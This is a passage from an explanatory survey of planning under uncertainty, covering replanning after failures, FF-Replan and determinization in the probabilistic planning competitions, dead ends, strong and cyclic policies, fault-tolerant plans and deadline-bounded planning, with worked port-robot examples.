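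In November 2009, the right-rear wheel stalled as well. JPL's *Further Tests Designed for Rover's Right-Rear Wheel* (2009) lists three possible causes: a failed motor, a jammed gearbox, or an obstruction such as a rock in the wheel. When engineers compared the two rear motors, the left one's electrical resistance was normal but the right one's stayed high, which a rock in the wheel wouldn't explain. JPL's *Another Stall of Right-Rear Wheel Ends Drive* explains that they had already begun to suspect an internal fault because the second stall came on faster than the first and ended with raised resistance.

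During these tests, the engineers also checked the right-front wheel, which they expected to be dead. On 12 December, it showed normal resistance and turned slightly, according to JPL's *Unexpected Wheel Test Results*. JPL's *Right-Front Wheel Rotations* (2009) reports that four days later the wheel appeared to turn normally for the first three of a drive's four segments, then stopped early in the last one.

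The wheel had been out of use for three years and nine months, so nobody knows when it became able to turn again. An actor that deletes r1's move actions has the same problem, because it never orders r1 to drive and so never gets evidence that the wheels have recovered. It has to test the wheels occasionally and set wheels(r1) back to true if they work.

### Failure facts in EvoPlan

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that updates its planning problem automatically after a failure. A language model writes and repairs plans, and a separate program checks each plan against the preconditions and effects of its actions. Navigation software then turns the actions into routes. If it can't find an acceptable route, or if the robot comes too close to a person on the way, the system adds a *failure fact* to the planning problem, such as "route 2 is blocked".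 It also removes the failed connection so that the next plan can't use it, which has the same effect as deleting one of r1's move actions.

Like Remote Agent, EvoPlan tries a quick response before it makes a new plan. When a person steps in front of the robot, EvoPlan marks the area around the person as blocked and sends the robot to the same destination by another path. On a wheeled robot in an office, this took a median of 0.22 seconds, compared with a median of 18 seconds to get a new plan from the language model.

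Nukapotula and colleagues also ran several kinds of simulated mission:

| Simulated mission | Result |
|---|---|
| Find an object | 4 of 5 trials completed |
| Find and inspect objects that the original problem didn't list | 3 of 5 trials completed |
| Visit three regions with people in the way | All regions covered in each of 4 runs, with two new plans per run and no collisions |
| Carry items through a crowded factory | 4 of 5 missions completed without a collision |

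In the first two missions, every plan passed the check, including those in the failed trials. Those trials failed because the navigation software aborted between four and ten times, so the robot couldn't carry out a correct plan from its position. The factory collision happened when a dense group of people left the robot no acceptable new route in time.

The third mission used Fast Downward, a classical planner, instead of the language model. It returned a new plan in a median of 0.1 seconds, so updating the planning problem can help without a language model. For the office runs in which people stepped into the robot's path, the researchers had generated the replacement plan in advance, so those runs tested only whether the robot could react and switch plans safely. The success rates are also very uncertain because there were so few trials of each kind.

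None of the failure facts in these experiments describes a fault in the robot itself. Nukapotula and colleagues mention a low battery as a possible addition. A seized wheel would be harder to add because the robot's failure to arrive can look like the result of a blocked route. Without a diagnosis, EvoPlan could remove one route after another from the problem while the robot stood still.

Facts about different failures also need to last for different lengths of time. In the office runs, EvoPlan unblocked 25 of the 28 areas it had marked, once it stopped tracking the person there. A fact about a seized wheel should last until the wheel is repaired or passes a test.

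## When replanning is enough and when it meets a dead end

Retrying, replanning and repair all start from the state that a failure leaves, so they work only if the actor can still reach the goal from there. A *dead end* is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. If container c1 sinks in the harbour and nothing in the port can lift it out, the planner will not find a way to deliver it, however many times the actor replans.

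Much of the evidence on how much replanning can achieve comes from FF-Replan, which won a competition for planners that reason about probability. It removed the probabilities from the problems, planned as if every action were certain, and replanned whenever something unexpected happened.

### Removing the probabilities from an action

*Determinization* turns a model with several possible results per action into a deterministic one. Suppose that loc1 is at the edge of the quay. A modeller adds "harbour" to the possible values of pos(c1) and gives take(r1, c1, loc1) three results:

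| Result | Probability | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Grip | 0.90 | pos(c1) ← r1, loaded(r1) ← true |
| Slip | 0.08 | none |
| Splash | 0.02 | pos(c1) ← harbour |

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes two ways to determinize such an action. *Single-outcome determinization* keeps only one result. The competition version of FF-Replan kept the most likely one, so take would always put c1 on r1, as in the port's original model.

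*All-outcomes determinization* turns each possible outcome of an action into a separate action. The planner can then use take-grip, take-slip or take-splash, which have the same preconditions and, in its model, always work. To deliver c1, it picks take-grip. FF-Replan records which original action each new action came from, so the actor performs the ordinary take action, which may still end in a slip or a splash.

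Both methods produce the usual plan of take, move and put. Only the all-outcomes model includes the harbour, but it treats a result with a 2% probability as no harder to obtain than one with a 90% probability. If the goal were to sink c1, a planner using this model would treat take as a reliable way to do it.

The rest of FF-Replan works much like Run-Lazy-Lookahead. A fast classical planner called FF makes a plan, and FF-Replan stores the action for each state the plan should pass through. It calls FF again only when it observes a state with no stored action.

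### The 2004 competition

The International Planning Competition added a probabilistic track in 2004. Its organisers, Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005), report in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* that ten planners from seven research groups took part. A server simulated the world by sending the planner a state, receiving an action, choosing one of the action's possible results at random and sending back the new state. Even a perfect planner could be unlucky, so each planner attempted each of 20 problems 30 times, with 15 minutes per problem for all 30 trials.

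Fourteen of the 20 problems were noisy versions of two classical puzzles. In Blocksworld, the planner stacks blocks into towers, and the gripper drops a block onto the table one time in four when picking it up or putting it down. In Boxworld, the planner delivers boxes by truck and plane, and a truck ends up in the wrong city one time in five. These mishaps delay the planner, but it can always correct them.

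FF-Replan won the overall ranking clearly. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems, with these results:

| Problems | Trials | Successes, single-outcome (the competition entry) | Successes, all-outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld and Boxworld (14 problems) | 420 | 360 | 420 |
| Filing documents | 30 | 14 | 29 |
| Air travel | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Tires, with a breakdown service | 30 | 30 | 30 |
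| Tires, without a breakdown service | 30 | 7 | 7 |
| Towers of Hanoise | 30 | 0 | 11 |
| Exploding blocks | 30 | 3 | 5 |

The single-outcome version failed every trial of two larger Blocksworld problems, apparently because FF took too long to find a plan. This surprised Yoon and colleagues because the all-outcomes version has more actions to search through. Their best explanation is that the all-outcomes version used failures as shortcuts. Putting a block on the table normally takes two actions, picking it up and setting it down, but a planner that can choose to drop the block needs only one.

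The air travel problem shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. An attempt to finish boarding works one time in 20, and an attempt to finish leaving the plane one time in 30. The most likely outcome of an attempt is that nothing happens, so in the single-outcome model no passenger ever boards and no plan exists. The all-outcomes version planned for success and repeated each action until it worked. Repetition was not penalised because the organisers had neglected to give the actions a cost.

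Replanning with all outcomes works when there are no dead ends, because the planner can then find a plan from every state that has some chance of running exactly as predicted. Since there are finitely many states, some smallest chance ε applies to all of them. The probability that k plans in a row go wrong is then at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, and the actor needs at most 1/ε plans on average. The argument requires the model to list the outcomes that really occur. It doesn't cover a robot that drops its container on every drive, because the planner keeps choosing an outcome with a probability of zero.

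### Problems designed to defeat a replanner

The organisers also designed some problems to defeat planners that ignore uncertainty. In *Tireworld*, a car drives through a network of locations and gets a flat tire on 15% of its moves. It can carry one spare, which it has to collect from one of the few locations that have them, and it reaches a dead end if it gets a flat without one.

The shortest route takes nine moves and passes no spares. Younes and colleagues calculate that a car on this route reaches the goal with probability 0.85⁹, or about 23%. A longer route that collects spares along the way raises this to just over 57%. Both versions of FF-Replan succeeded in 7 of 30 trials (23%). A determinized model gives the planner no reason to collect a spare, because the single-outcome model contains no flats and in the all-outcomes model the planner can always choose a move without a flat.

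Another version of the problem includes a breakdown service, so the goal can always be reached. FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 trials but did not get a positive score. Each call to the service deducted 100 points, as much as the goal was worth. Taking the shortest route and calling for help after every flat tire gives an expected score of −29, compared with almost 45 for the best strategy. An action that rescues the actor from every dead end can therefore produce a perfect success rate without recovering most of the lost score.

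*Exploding Blocksworld* adds a charge to every block. Each time the gripper puts down a block that still has its charge, there is a 30% chance that the charge goes off, which destroys whatever is underneath and leaves the block harmless. The usual way to solve a Blocksworld problem is to start by unstacking everything onto the table. Putting down seven blocks this way destroys the table with probability 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. A careful planner instead puts each block down repeatedly on a block that isn't needed, until the charge goes off.

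*Towers of Hanoise* is a noisy version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The planner can move one or two disks at a time, and either kind of move may lose a disk forever. Single moves are safer until the largest disk has moved, and double moves are better after that. Switching at the right moment succeeds 62% of the time, while always using double moves takes fewer steps but succeeds only 37% of the time. The all-outcomes version of FF-Replan succeeded in 11 of 30 trials, also 37%, as expected if it minimised the number of steps.

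FF-Replan did much worse in a separate ranking for the six problems outside Blocksworld and Boxworld. A planner from the University of Massachusetts came first, although a server bug had inflated its Tireworld score by letting it perform actions whose preconditions didn't hold. Younes and colleagues attribute FF-Replan's overall victory mainly to the "disproportionate number of noisy classical planning problems".

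### The 2006 competition and later winners

The 2006 competition had nine kinds of problem, or domains, with 15 problems each and again 30 trials per problem. The official winner was FPG, which succeeded in 54% of its trials, according to Bonet and Givan (2006), in *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition*. Robert Givan was both an organiser and one of FF-Replan's developers, and FF-Replan ran outside the ranking. Averaged over the nine domains, its all-outcomes version succeeded in 77% of trials. Yoon and colleagues give the success rates for each domain:

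| Domain | Dead ends? | All-outcomes | Single-outcome | Best official entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| Zenoworld (air travel) | No | 100% | 7% | 27% |
| Elevators | No | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | No | 86% | 77% | 100% |
| Tireworld | Yes | 82% | 69% | 91% |
| Drive | Yes | 71% | 0% | 56% |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 54% | 0% | 23% |
| Exploding Blocksworld | Yes | 52% | 52% | 43% |
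| Schedule | Yes | 51% | 0% | 54% |

The all-outcomes version averaged 95% in the four domains without dead ends and 62% in the five with them. It still did better than every official entrant in three of those five, so dead ends alone did not put it behind planners that reasoned about probability. Yoon and colleagues think it did better there because it coped better with large problems.

They also found that many of the problems with dead ends were easier than they looked. Exploding Blocksworld seldom required the planner to account for explosions, partly because destroying the table no longer ended the trial at once. The Tireworld rules were harsher than in 2004, with a 40% chance of losing a tire on each move and only a 50% chance that changing one would work, according to *Probabilistic Relational Planning with First Order Decision Diagrams* (2014). But FF-Replan's successful trials took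 only 2.7 actions on average, and many of the problems required no careful choice of route. Yoon and colleagues say FF-Replan seemed to have been lucky on the rest.

FF-Replan also took a long time to succeed in some domains. In Blocksworld, a planner called FOALP solved every problem and needed about half as many actions as FF-Replan. *POrTAL* (2025), which presents a robot planner influenced by FF-Replan, gives a household example of the same weakness. A robot is looking for a cup that is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table, which it could check on the way. FF-Replan generally goes straight to the desk and has to come back if the cup isn't there.

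Later winners still replanned but gave more weight to chance. RFF won in 2008. Like FF-Replan, it calls FF on a determinized problem. Before it acts, however, it keeps adding plans for other possible states until the plans cover most of what is likely to happen (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2017, *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*). PROST won in 2011 and 2014, and DiSProD won in 2023 (Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner, 2024, *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan*). PROST searches a tree that includes the chance results of actions, and uses a single-outcome determinization only for its first estimates of how good each action is. DiSProD approximates the distribution of future states, chooses one action and then plans again.

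None of these later victories was a direct win over FF-Replan. In 2011 the competition adopted a new modelling language in which many random changes can happen at once. FF-Replan is hard to adapt to this language, so Gimelfarb and colleagues left FF-Replan out of their comparison. But they note that determinization with replanning also proved effective in 2023, when the problems included continuous quantities for the first time.

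### Probabilistically interesting problems

FF-Replan's success led to suggestions that planners might not need to reason about probability. In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiébaux (2007) replied by defining *probabilistically interesting* problems, on which discarding the probabilities does harm. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* informally restates their definition as three conditions, all of which a problem must meet.

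A planner that calculates risk can do better than FF-Replan only if the problem offers more than one path to the goal. If the only way to loc2 is over a bridge, and one container in ten falls off it into the harbour, both planners will still send r1 over the bridge.

The actor must also have *a choice between the paths*, meaning that in some state it has two actions with different probabilities of leading onto one of the paths. Suppose two ferries go to loc2, one of which often sinks, and a dispatcher tosses a coin to assign r1 to a ferry. There are two paths, but r1 can't choose between them, so no planner can do better than another.

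Finally, there must be a *non-trivially avoidable dead end*. A dead end is avoidable if, at some state, one action is more likely to lead to it than another. It is non-trivially avoidable if that state lies on a path from the start to the goal, and the actor could still reach the goal after either action. A problem can fail this condition in three ways:

- *It has no dead ends.* In the noisy version of Blocksworld, the worst mishap is a dropped block.
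- *Its dead ends are unavoidable.* If two roads lead to loc2 and r1 loses one container in ten in the harbour on either of them, it makes no difference which road it takes.
- *Its dead ends are trivially avoidable.* If a third road ends in the sea, no plan for reaching loc2 uses it. FF-Replan stays off this road without knowing any probabilities, since it only ever chooses actions that begin some possible route to the goal.

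These conditions concern the chance of reaching the goal, not the effort it takes. The search for the cup has no dead end, so it isn't probabilistically interesting in this sense, although a planner that considers both places will save the robot some walking.

### The climber

Little and Thiébaux's simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen down. People nearby will certainly put the ladder back if the climber calls for help. The climber can also climb down without it, but falls and dies with a probability of 40%. In the code for the problem, Thiébaux and Little, in *Climber*, define three actions:

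| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Climb without ladder | On the roof, alive | On the ground; with probability 0.4, no longer alive |
| Call for help | On the roof, alive, ladder on the ground | Ladder raised |
| Climb with ladder | On the roof, alive, ladder raised | On the ground |

The goal is to be on the ground and alive. Calling for help and then using the ladder takes two actions and always works. Climbing down directly takes one action and works 60% of the time.

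Single-outcome determinization keeps only the more likely result of the direct climb, which is survival. Both plans are then certain to work in the model, and a planner that looks for the shortest plan chooses the direct climb. All-outcomes determinization splits the direct climb into two actions, one that the climber survives and one that kills the climber. The planner can use the first, which again gives it a one-action plan. With either method, the planner chooses the direct climb, and the climber risks death.

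If the climber falls, the observed state differs from the prediction and FF-Replan calls its planner again. All three actions require the climber to be alive and on the roof, so the planner correctly finds no plan. The monitoring also worked. The mistake was the choice of the first action, when the climber could still have called for help and nothing unexpected had happened to trigger replanning. FF-Replan would make the same choice in each of 30 trials, and the climber would die in about 12 of them.

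The direct climb saves only one action. If a death counted as much as L actions, the direct climb would average the equivalent of 1 + 0.4L actions, compared with 2 for the ladder. It would be better only if L were less than 2.5.

A planner using a third determinization does choose the ladder. Like the all-outcomes method, this determinization turns each result into a separate action, but it gives each action a cost of −log p, where p is the probability of that result. The costs along a plan add up to −log of the probability that the whole plan runs as predicted, so the lowest-cost plan is the one most likely to do so. With natural logarithms, the direct climb has a cost of 0.51 and the ladder plan has a cost of 0.

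This method can go wrong when success is spread over several plans. Suppose the helpers bring one of three ladders, each with probability 1/3, and the climber has to use a different action to climb down each one. Calling for help is still completely safe. But any single plan covers only one ladder, so it has a one-in-three chance of running as written and a cost of 1.10. The direct climb, with a cost of 0.51, looks better again.

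A pessimistic determinization can also work. In Little and Thiébaux's *triangle Tireworld*, a car crosses a triangular road network with a 50% chance of a flat on every move, and exactly one path has a spare at every location. If a shorter route required five moves in a row without a flat, the car would get through about 3% of the time. Pineda and Zilberstein point out that a planner can find the best policy for every size of this problem by assuming that every move causes a flat, because then only the path with spares leads to the goal.

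The same pessimism would be useless in noisy Blocksworld, where a planner that expects every grip to fail cannot find a way to build a tower. Yoon and colleagues note that it is easy to construct a domain in which any given rule for choosing a single result does badly. Little and Thiébaux's conditions therefore identify problems on which determinization can discard something essential, but whether it does depends on the problem and on which results the designer keeps.

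### Avoidable and unavoidable dead ends

Many problems contain both avoidable and unavoidable dead ends. *ASNets* (2019), a paper on neural networks that learn to plan, describes Exploding Blocksworld as an example. In the 2004 problem, a planner can make most of the charges harmless by setting the blocks down on four others that the goal doesn't need. But two moves must be made either before a safe spot is available or directly onto a block that belongs in the goal. Each has a 30% chance of ending the attempt, so the best possible success rate is 0.7², or 49%.

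The organisers' calculations make it possible to separate the failures that better planning would have prevented from the rest. The table uses the results of the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan in 2004:

| Problem | Best possible success rate | FF-Replan | Unavoidable failures | Avoidable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | 49% | 17% | 51% | 32% |
| Tires, without a breakdown service | 57% | 23% | 43% | 34% |
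| Towers of Hanoise | 62% | 37% | 38% | 25% |

With only 30 trials per problem, FF-Replan's true rates could easily differ from these by ten percentage points. Still, even a perfect planner would have failed more than half as often as FF-Replan on each of the three problems, so the raw failure rate overstates how many failures come from ignoring the probabilities.

When the risk of a dead end is unavoidable, a model with probabilities can still help the actor decide whether to begin, though it can't improve the actor's chances. An actor that knows it has a 49% chance of success might choose a smaller goal or not attempt the task. FF-Replan can't make this estimate because every plan it finds is certain to succeed in its model.

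Whether an actor can avoid a dead end also depends on which actions it has. The climber could not avoid the risk if nobody were within earshot. In the port, putting a net under the edge of the quay would turn a splash into an ordinary slip, which r1 could recover from by retrying.

### How often this matters

One objection to Little and Thiébaux is that few real tasks resemble the climber. Yoon and colleagues argue that in real problems the result the actor wants is often quite likely, and that optimistic planning then tends to work well. The competitions lend this some support, since even in 2006, when five of the nine domains had dead ends, a planner could ignore them in many of the individual problems without doing worse.

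Optimism can also be useful when there is little time to plan. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) tested a planner that simulates possible futures at random and steers towards intermediate goals. On Tireworld, a greedy version that concentrated on these goals did better than UCT, a standard search method, when each had fewer than ten simulated runs, but its advantage disappeared as the number of runs increased. The researchers included triangle Tireworld as a worst case for a greedy planner.

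The competitions can't show how common such problems are in practice, because their organisers invented the problems. Noisy puzzles made up 70% of the 2004 set. Yoon and colleagues attributed FF-Replan's success to problems that did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty, and they suggested using a replanner to check that future problems were hard enough. Later organisers took Little and Thiébaux's conditions into account when designing domains, according to Gimelfarb and colleagues.

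The frequency of avoidable dead ends is also a poor measure of how much they matter, because a single irreversible failure can do more harm than thousands of reversible ones. Suppose that r1 can drive to loc2 along the quay or take an inland road that adds one action to the delivery. On either road, r1 drops c1 on 2% of its drives and has to go back for it, which adds about 0.06 actions to the average delivery. On the quay, c1 also falls into the harbour once in every 1,000 deliveries. If losing a container is as bad as taking 5,000 extra actions, this risk adds the equivalent of 5 actions to the average delivery, about 80 times as much as the recoverable drops.

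FF-Replan would always take the quay and would complete 99.9% of its deliveries, but its average result would be about four actions worse than that of a planner that used the inland road. The quay would be the right choice only if losing a container were less bad than taking about 1,000 extra actions.

Mausam and colleagues list safety, lost opportunities and dead ends among the problems with relying on replanning for a planetary rover, which nobody can rescue. A robot that works near a staircase runs a similar risk on every trip, even if nearly all of its other mistakes are easy to correct.

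Experience may not reveal the risk in time. If r1 made 500 deliveries along the quay, it would have a 61% chance of losing no containers. In that case, its operators would have 500 successes as evidence that the quay was safe, and each delivery would have taken one action fewer than on the inland road.

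## Planning for failures in advance

A replanner works out its response after a failure happens, but a planner can prepare one beforehand if its model lists the failure among an action's possible results. The prediction function γ then returns a set of states, so a plain list of actions is no longer enough as a plan.

Take the fall, in which robot r1 loses container c1 as it drives off. Let f be the state that follows, with r1 empty at loc2 and c1 still at loc1. A modeller who wants to include the fall writes

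γ(s₁, move(r1, loc1, loc2)) = {s₂, f}.

The model gives no probabilities for the two results in the set. Ghallab and colleagues stress that this differs from treating them as equally likely.

The right action after the drive now depends on the result. In s₂ the robot should put c1 down, and in f it should drive back. A *policy* π handles this by giving an action for each state in some set. The actor observes the state, performs the action π gives for it, and repeats until it reaches a state for which π gives none.

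### Weak, strong and strong cyclic solutions

Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking*, distinguish three kinds of solution by how surely the actor reaches the goal:

- *Weak:* at least one possible run ends at the goal.
- *Strong:* every run ends at the goal, and no run passes through the same state twice, so there is a limit on the number of actions.
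- *Strong cyclic:* runs may loop, but the actor stops only at the goal, and from every state it can get into, some continuation leads there.

The fall allows one of each:

| Solution | Policy | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | In s₀ take, in s₁ move, in s₂ put | If c1 falls, the actor stops in f after 2 actions |
| Strong cyclic | The same, and in f drive back to loc1 | No limit |
| Strong | r2 sets down c2, fetches c1 and puts it down at loc2 | 5 actions |

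The weak solution is the original three-step plan in a different notation. The strong solution exists only because r2 never drops anything in this model. If r2 were out of service, the strong cyclic policy would be the best available.

Whether a strong solution exists also depends on the goal. In the textbook's harbour example, one policy is certain to deliver an item to one of two gates. If the item must reach the second gate, no strong solution exists, because a delivery may end at the first gate, and the actor then has to bring the item back and try again.

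The strong cyclic policy has one more entry than the weak one, for driving back from f. This returns the port to s₀, where the policy starts over. Run-Lookahead performs the same actions after a fall, so the average is again 3/(1 − q) actions when r1 loses its load on a fraction q of drives. But here the actor looks up each action in a table of four entries and never calls a planner.

Nau describes a way to build such a policy that amounts to replanning before the actor moves. The procedure uses a classical planner to find any plan that reaches the goal if every result is favourable. It then finds the states where an unfavourable result could leave the actor with no planned action, and plans from each of them. In the port example, the first call to the planner returns the weak solution, which has no action for f. The second call, from f, returns a drive back followed by the original plan,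 so only the drive back is new.

If the planner finds no plan from one of these states, the procedure forbids the action that could lead there and looks for another plan. FF-Replan has no such step. On the climber's problem, a planner with this step would find no plan from the state in which the climber is dead, so it would forbid the direct climb and have the climber call for help.

### The fairness assumption

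A strong cyclic solution reaches the goal only if the run is *fair*, meaning that if the actor keeps repeating an action in the same state, each of the action's listed results eventually occurs. A loaded die is fair in this sense as long as every face has some fixed chance of coming up.

Listing an accident as a possible result does not protect the actor from a permanent fault that looks the same. If r1's loading platform is broken and c1 falls on every drive, the run is unfair, because the model lists s₂ as a possible result but it never happens. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of an unreliable power button, which will eventually turn the device on if pressed repeatedly, unless the button is completely broken. They warn that cyclic solutions may therefore be unacceptable in safety-critical applications.

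One remedy is a *policy with memory*, which can choose different actions in the same state depending on what has happened so far. For example, a policy can let r1 attempt up to three loaded drives and hand over to r2 if they all fail. This is a strong solution, because every run reaches the goal within 13 actions, at most eight by r1 and five by r2, even if r1 never succeeds. However, it requires r2 to be working, and storing the count of attempts, from 0 to 3, multiplies the port's 256 combinations of values by four.

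### The expected cost of a policy

If the modeller also knows the probabilities, a planner can look for the policy with the lowest average cost. In a *stochastic shortest path problem*, action a has a cost c(s, a) in state s and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Let V(s) be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from s. It is 0 at the goal, and everywhere else

V(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

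The sum in the bracket is the cost of the next action plus the average cost of what remains afterwards, and the planner picks the action that minimizes it.

Two states are enough for an example. In s₀, r1 stands beside c1 and can grip it in two ways. A quick grip costs 1 and slips half the time. A careful grip costs 3 and never slips. In s₁, r1 holds c1 and drives off. Four times in five it arrives with c1 and puts it down, and otherwise it arrives empty and drives back to s₀. Both cases take two actions, so

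V(s₀) = min { 1 + ½V(s₀) + ½V(s₁), 3 + V(s₁) }

V(s₁) = 2 + ⅕V(s₀).

If the quick grip is better, the first equation simplifies to V(s₀) = 2 + V(s₁). Substituting the second gives V(s₀) = 4 + ⅕V(s₀), so V(s₀) = 5 and V(s₁) = 3. The careful grip would give 3 + 3 = 6, which is worse than 5, so the quick grip is better.

Larger problems have too many policies to check this way. *Value iteration* starts with a guess for the value of every state and applies the right-hand sides repeatedly. Starting from 0 and 0, the values become 1 and 2, then 2.5 and 2.2, and they approach 5 and 3.

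### Dead ends and the chance of success

Now suppose that the quick grip holds c1 half the time, slips 48% of the time, and drops c1 into the harbour 2% of the time. Nothing can bring c1 back, so the cost of reaching the goal after a drop is infinite. A 2% chance of an infinite cost makes the average infinite, so every policy that uses the quick grip has V(s₀) = ∞. The careful grip gives V(s₀) = 6.25, so the planner chooses it. Minimizing expected cost still works here because one policy never reaches the dead end.

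The equation stops working if the careful grip also loses a container, say once in 1,000 pickups. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so the equation cannot distinguish a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-50 risk. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, describe unavoidable dead ends as common, for example where actions can fail or resources can run out.

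A common replacement is to maximise the probability of success. Let W(s) be the highest probability of ever reaching the goal from s. It is 1 at the goal and 0 at a dead end, and elsewhere

W(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′).

For a robot that always uses the quick grip, W(s₀) = 0.5W(s₁) + 0.48W(s₀) and W(s₁) = 0.8 + 0.2W(s₀), which gives W(s₀) = 20/21, or about 95.2%. The careful grip gives 99.9%, so the planner chooses it.

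Unlike the cost equation, this equation can have a false solution. If r1 can also wait in s₀, waiting leaves W(s₀) unchanged, so the equation also holds with W(s₀) = 1, as if the robot could succeed by waiting forever. A search that starts with optimistic values and lowers them can stop at this false solution, while value iteration that starts from zero finds the right one. Steinmetz and colleagues tested a method that removes such loops between searches. Their new version of it raised coverage, the share of problems solved, by 32% on benchmarks with loops.

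Maximising the chance of success also ignores effort, so a planner would accept a thousand extra actions to raise that chance by one in a million. Researchers have proposed choosing the policy that takes the least effort among those with the highest chance of success. Another option is to maximise the chance of success within a fixed limit on effort, which also prevents endless loops if every action counts towards the limit.

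A modeller can instead give the dead end a finite cost, as in the comparison of the quay with the inland road. The careful grip then has the lower expected cost if losing c1 counts as more than about 32 actions. The planner again has a single number to minimise, but someone has to decide how many actions a lost container should count as.

### Plans for at most k faults

Strong solutions allow for every listed result happening any number of times, which is very cautious if most of the results are rare faults. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2003), in *Synthesis of Fault Tolerant Plans for Non-Deterministic Domains*, point out that nondeterminism often comes from infrequent errors in actions that are otherwise deterministic. They define an *n-fault-tolerant plan* as one guaranteed to recover from up to n errors during execution. In their follow-up, *Fault Tolerant Planning* (2004), they separate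 an action's likely primary effects from its unlikely secondary ones, and count only the secondary effects as faults.

A planner can find a plan that tolerates up to k faults by adding a fault counter to the state. While the counter is below k, an action may have either its primary or its secondary effects. Once the counter reaches k, only the primary effects are possible. The planner then searches for a strong solution to this modified problem.

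In the port, each fall adds three actions, so a plan that tolerates k falls takes at most 3 + 3k actions. The guarantee fails only if r1 drops c1 more than k times in a row, which has probability qᵏ⁺¹ if the falls are independent.

A plan that tolerates one fault is still stricter than a weak plan. It cannot use an action if a single fault can drop c1 into the harbour. But it may use the action if c1 is lost only when the gripper slips and a safety net also tears, while a strong or strong cyclic solution may not.

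The plan depends heavily on how the modeller counts a hardware fault. If each fall counts as a separate fault, a broken platform will eventually cause more than k faults, however large k is. If the modeller instead treats the break itself as one fault that sets platform(r1) to false, a plan that tolerates one fault has to include a handover to r2, and the actor needs some way to observe the break.

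Domshlak (2013), in another paper titled *Fault Tolerant Planning*, places this approach between classical planning, which is extremely optimistic about what actions will do, and contingent planning, which is extremely pessimistic and prepares for every possibility. Many everyday situations call for something in between.

### What advance planning costs

The first cost is computation. When a modeller describes the problem with variables instead of listing every state, the worst-case difficulty of deciding whether a solution exists rises as follows:

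| Problem | Difficulty | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planning | PSPACE-complete | No known method is fast in the worst case |
| Strong or strong cyclic solution, actor sees the whole state | EXPTIME-complete | Every method needs exponential time in the worst case |
| Strong or strong cyclic solution, actor sees only part of the state | 2-EXPTIME-complete | Every method needs doubly exponential time in the worst case |

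The last step is so large because an actor that cannot see the whole state has to plan for sets of states. The port has 56 physically possible states, but the states an actor considers possible could form any of 2⁵⁶ − 1 non-empty sets, or about 7 × 10¹⁶.

These are worst cases, but larger models also slow planners down in practice. In *Fault-Tolerant Planning under Uncertainty*, Pineda, Lu and colleagues (2013) found that including possible errors significantly degraded the performance of planners such as LAO\*, a standard search method for problems with probabilistic outcomes, because the number of reachable states grew dramatically. They instead planned for a limited number of faults and kept planning during execution, and they report that this combination can be near-optimal.

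The model and the policy can also become very large. Nau notes that if an action can cause any combination of k effects, a modeller who lists every possible outcome needs 2ᵏ entries. A drive with ten possible side effects would need 1,024. A policy stays small when different mishaps lead back to the same state, which is why four entries are enough for any number of falls. But if each of 20 containers may or may not be lying on the ground, the policy has to cover over a million situations.

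Limiting the number of faults greatly reduces the number of cases to plan for. If any step of a 100-step plan can go wrong, the plan can unfold in 101 ways with at most one fault, 5,051 with at most two and 166,751 with at most three, ignoring faults during the recoveries. Without a limit, the number is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

The third difficulty is measuring the probabilities. Ghallab and colleagues warn that probabilities assigned without detailed statistics can produce misleading plans. Rare failures are the hardest to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the careful grip loses fewer than one container in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 pickups in a row without a loss.

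A model without probabilities gives every listed result the same importance, so no one has to estimate how likely each result is. Ghallab and colleagues consider this appropriate for events like a power failure on an aircraft, which the actor has to be ready for however unlikely it is.

### Uncertain actions under a deadline

The best response to a possible failure can depend on how much time is left. Suppose r1 has two ways to deliver c1. The risky way takes 5 minutes and works 90% of the time, but destroys c1 if it fails. The safe way takes 10 minutes and works half the time, and r1 can repeat it after a failure. With 30 minutes available, r1 does best by making up to two safe attempts and using the risky way only if both fail. This plan succeeds 97.5% of the time, compared with 90% for using the risky way immediately and 87.5% for making up to three safe attempts.

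*Online Planning in MDPs with Stochastic Durative Actions* (Berman, Brafman and Karpas, 2025) discusses this kind of trade-off and presents TP-MCTS, a planner for uncertain actions that take time and can overlap. TP-MCTS searches for a second or so, chooses an action and a time to start it, observes the result and searches again. During each search, it samples possible futures and builds them into a tree. Each branch also stores the timing constraints on its actions, so the planner can discard futures that would miss the deadline. The planner estimates the chance of success at the end of a branch from how quickly the goal can be reached in a simplified version of the problem, instead of running a full simulation.

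One version of TP-MCTS starts the chosen action as early as possible. The other keeps an estimate of success for each possible starting time. Berman and colleagues compared both with a 2008 planner by Mausam and Weld, which can start an action only when another one ends, and with a version of that planner that used the same kind of tree search. They set each deadline to the length of an optimal plan plus the time for one failed action. These are some of the success rates over 100 trials with one second per decision:

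| Problem | TP-MCTS, earliest start | TP-MCTS, chosen start | 2008 planner | 2008 planner with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary rover, smallest | 91% | 67% | 79% | 92% |
| Planetary rover, medium | 83% | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Machine shop, smallest | 96% | 75% | 21% | 52% |
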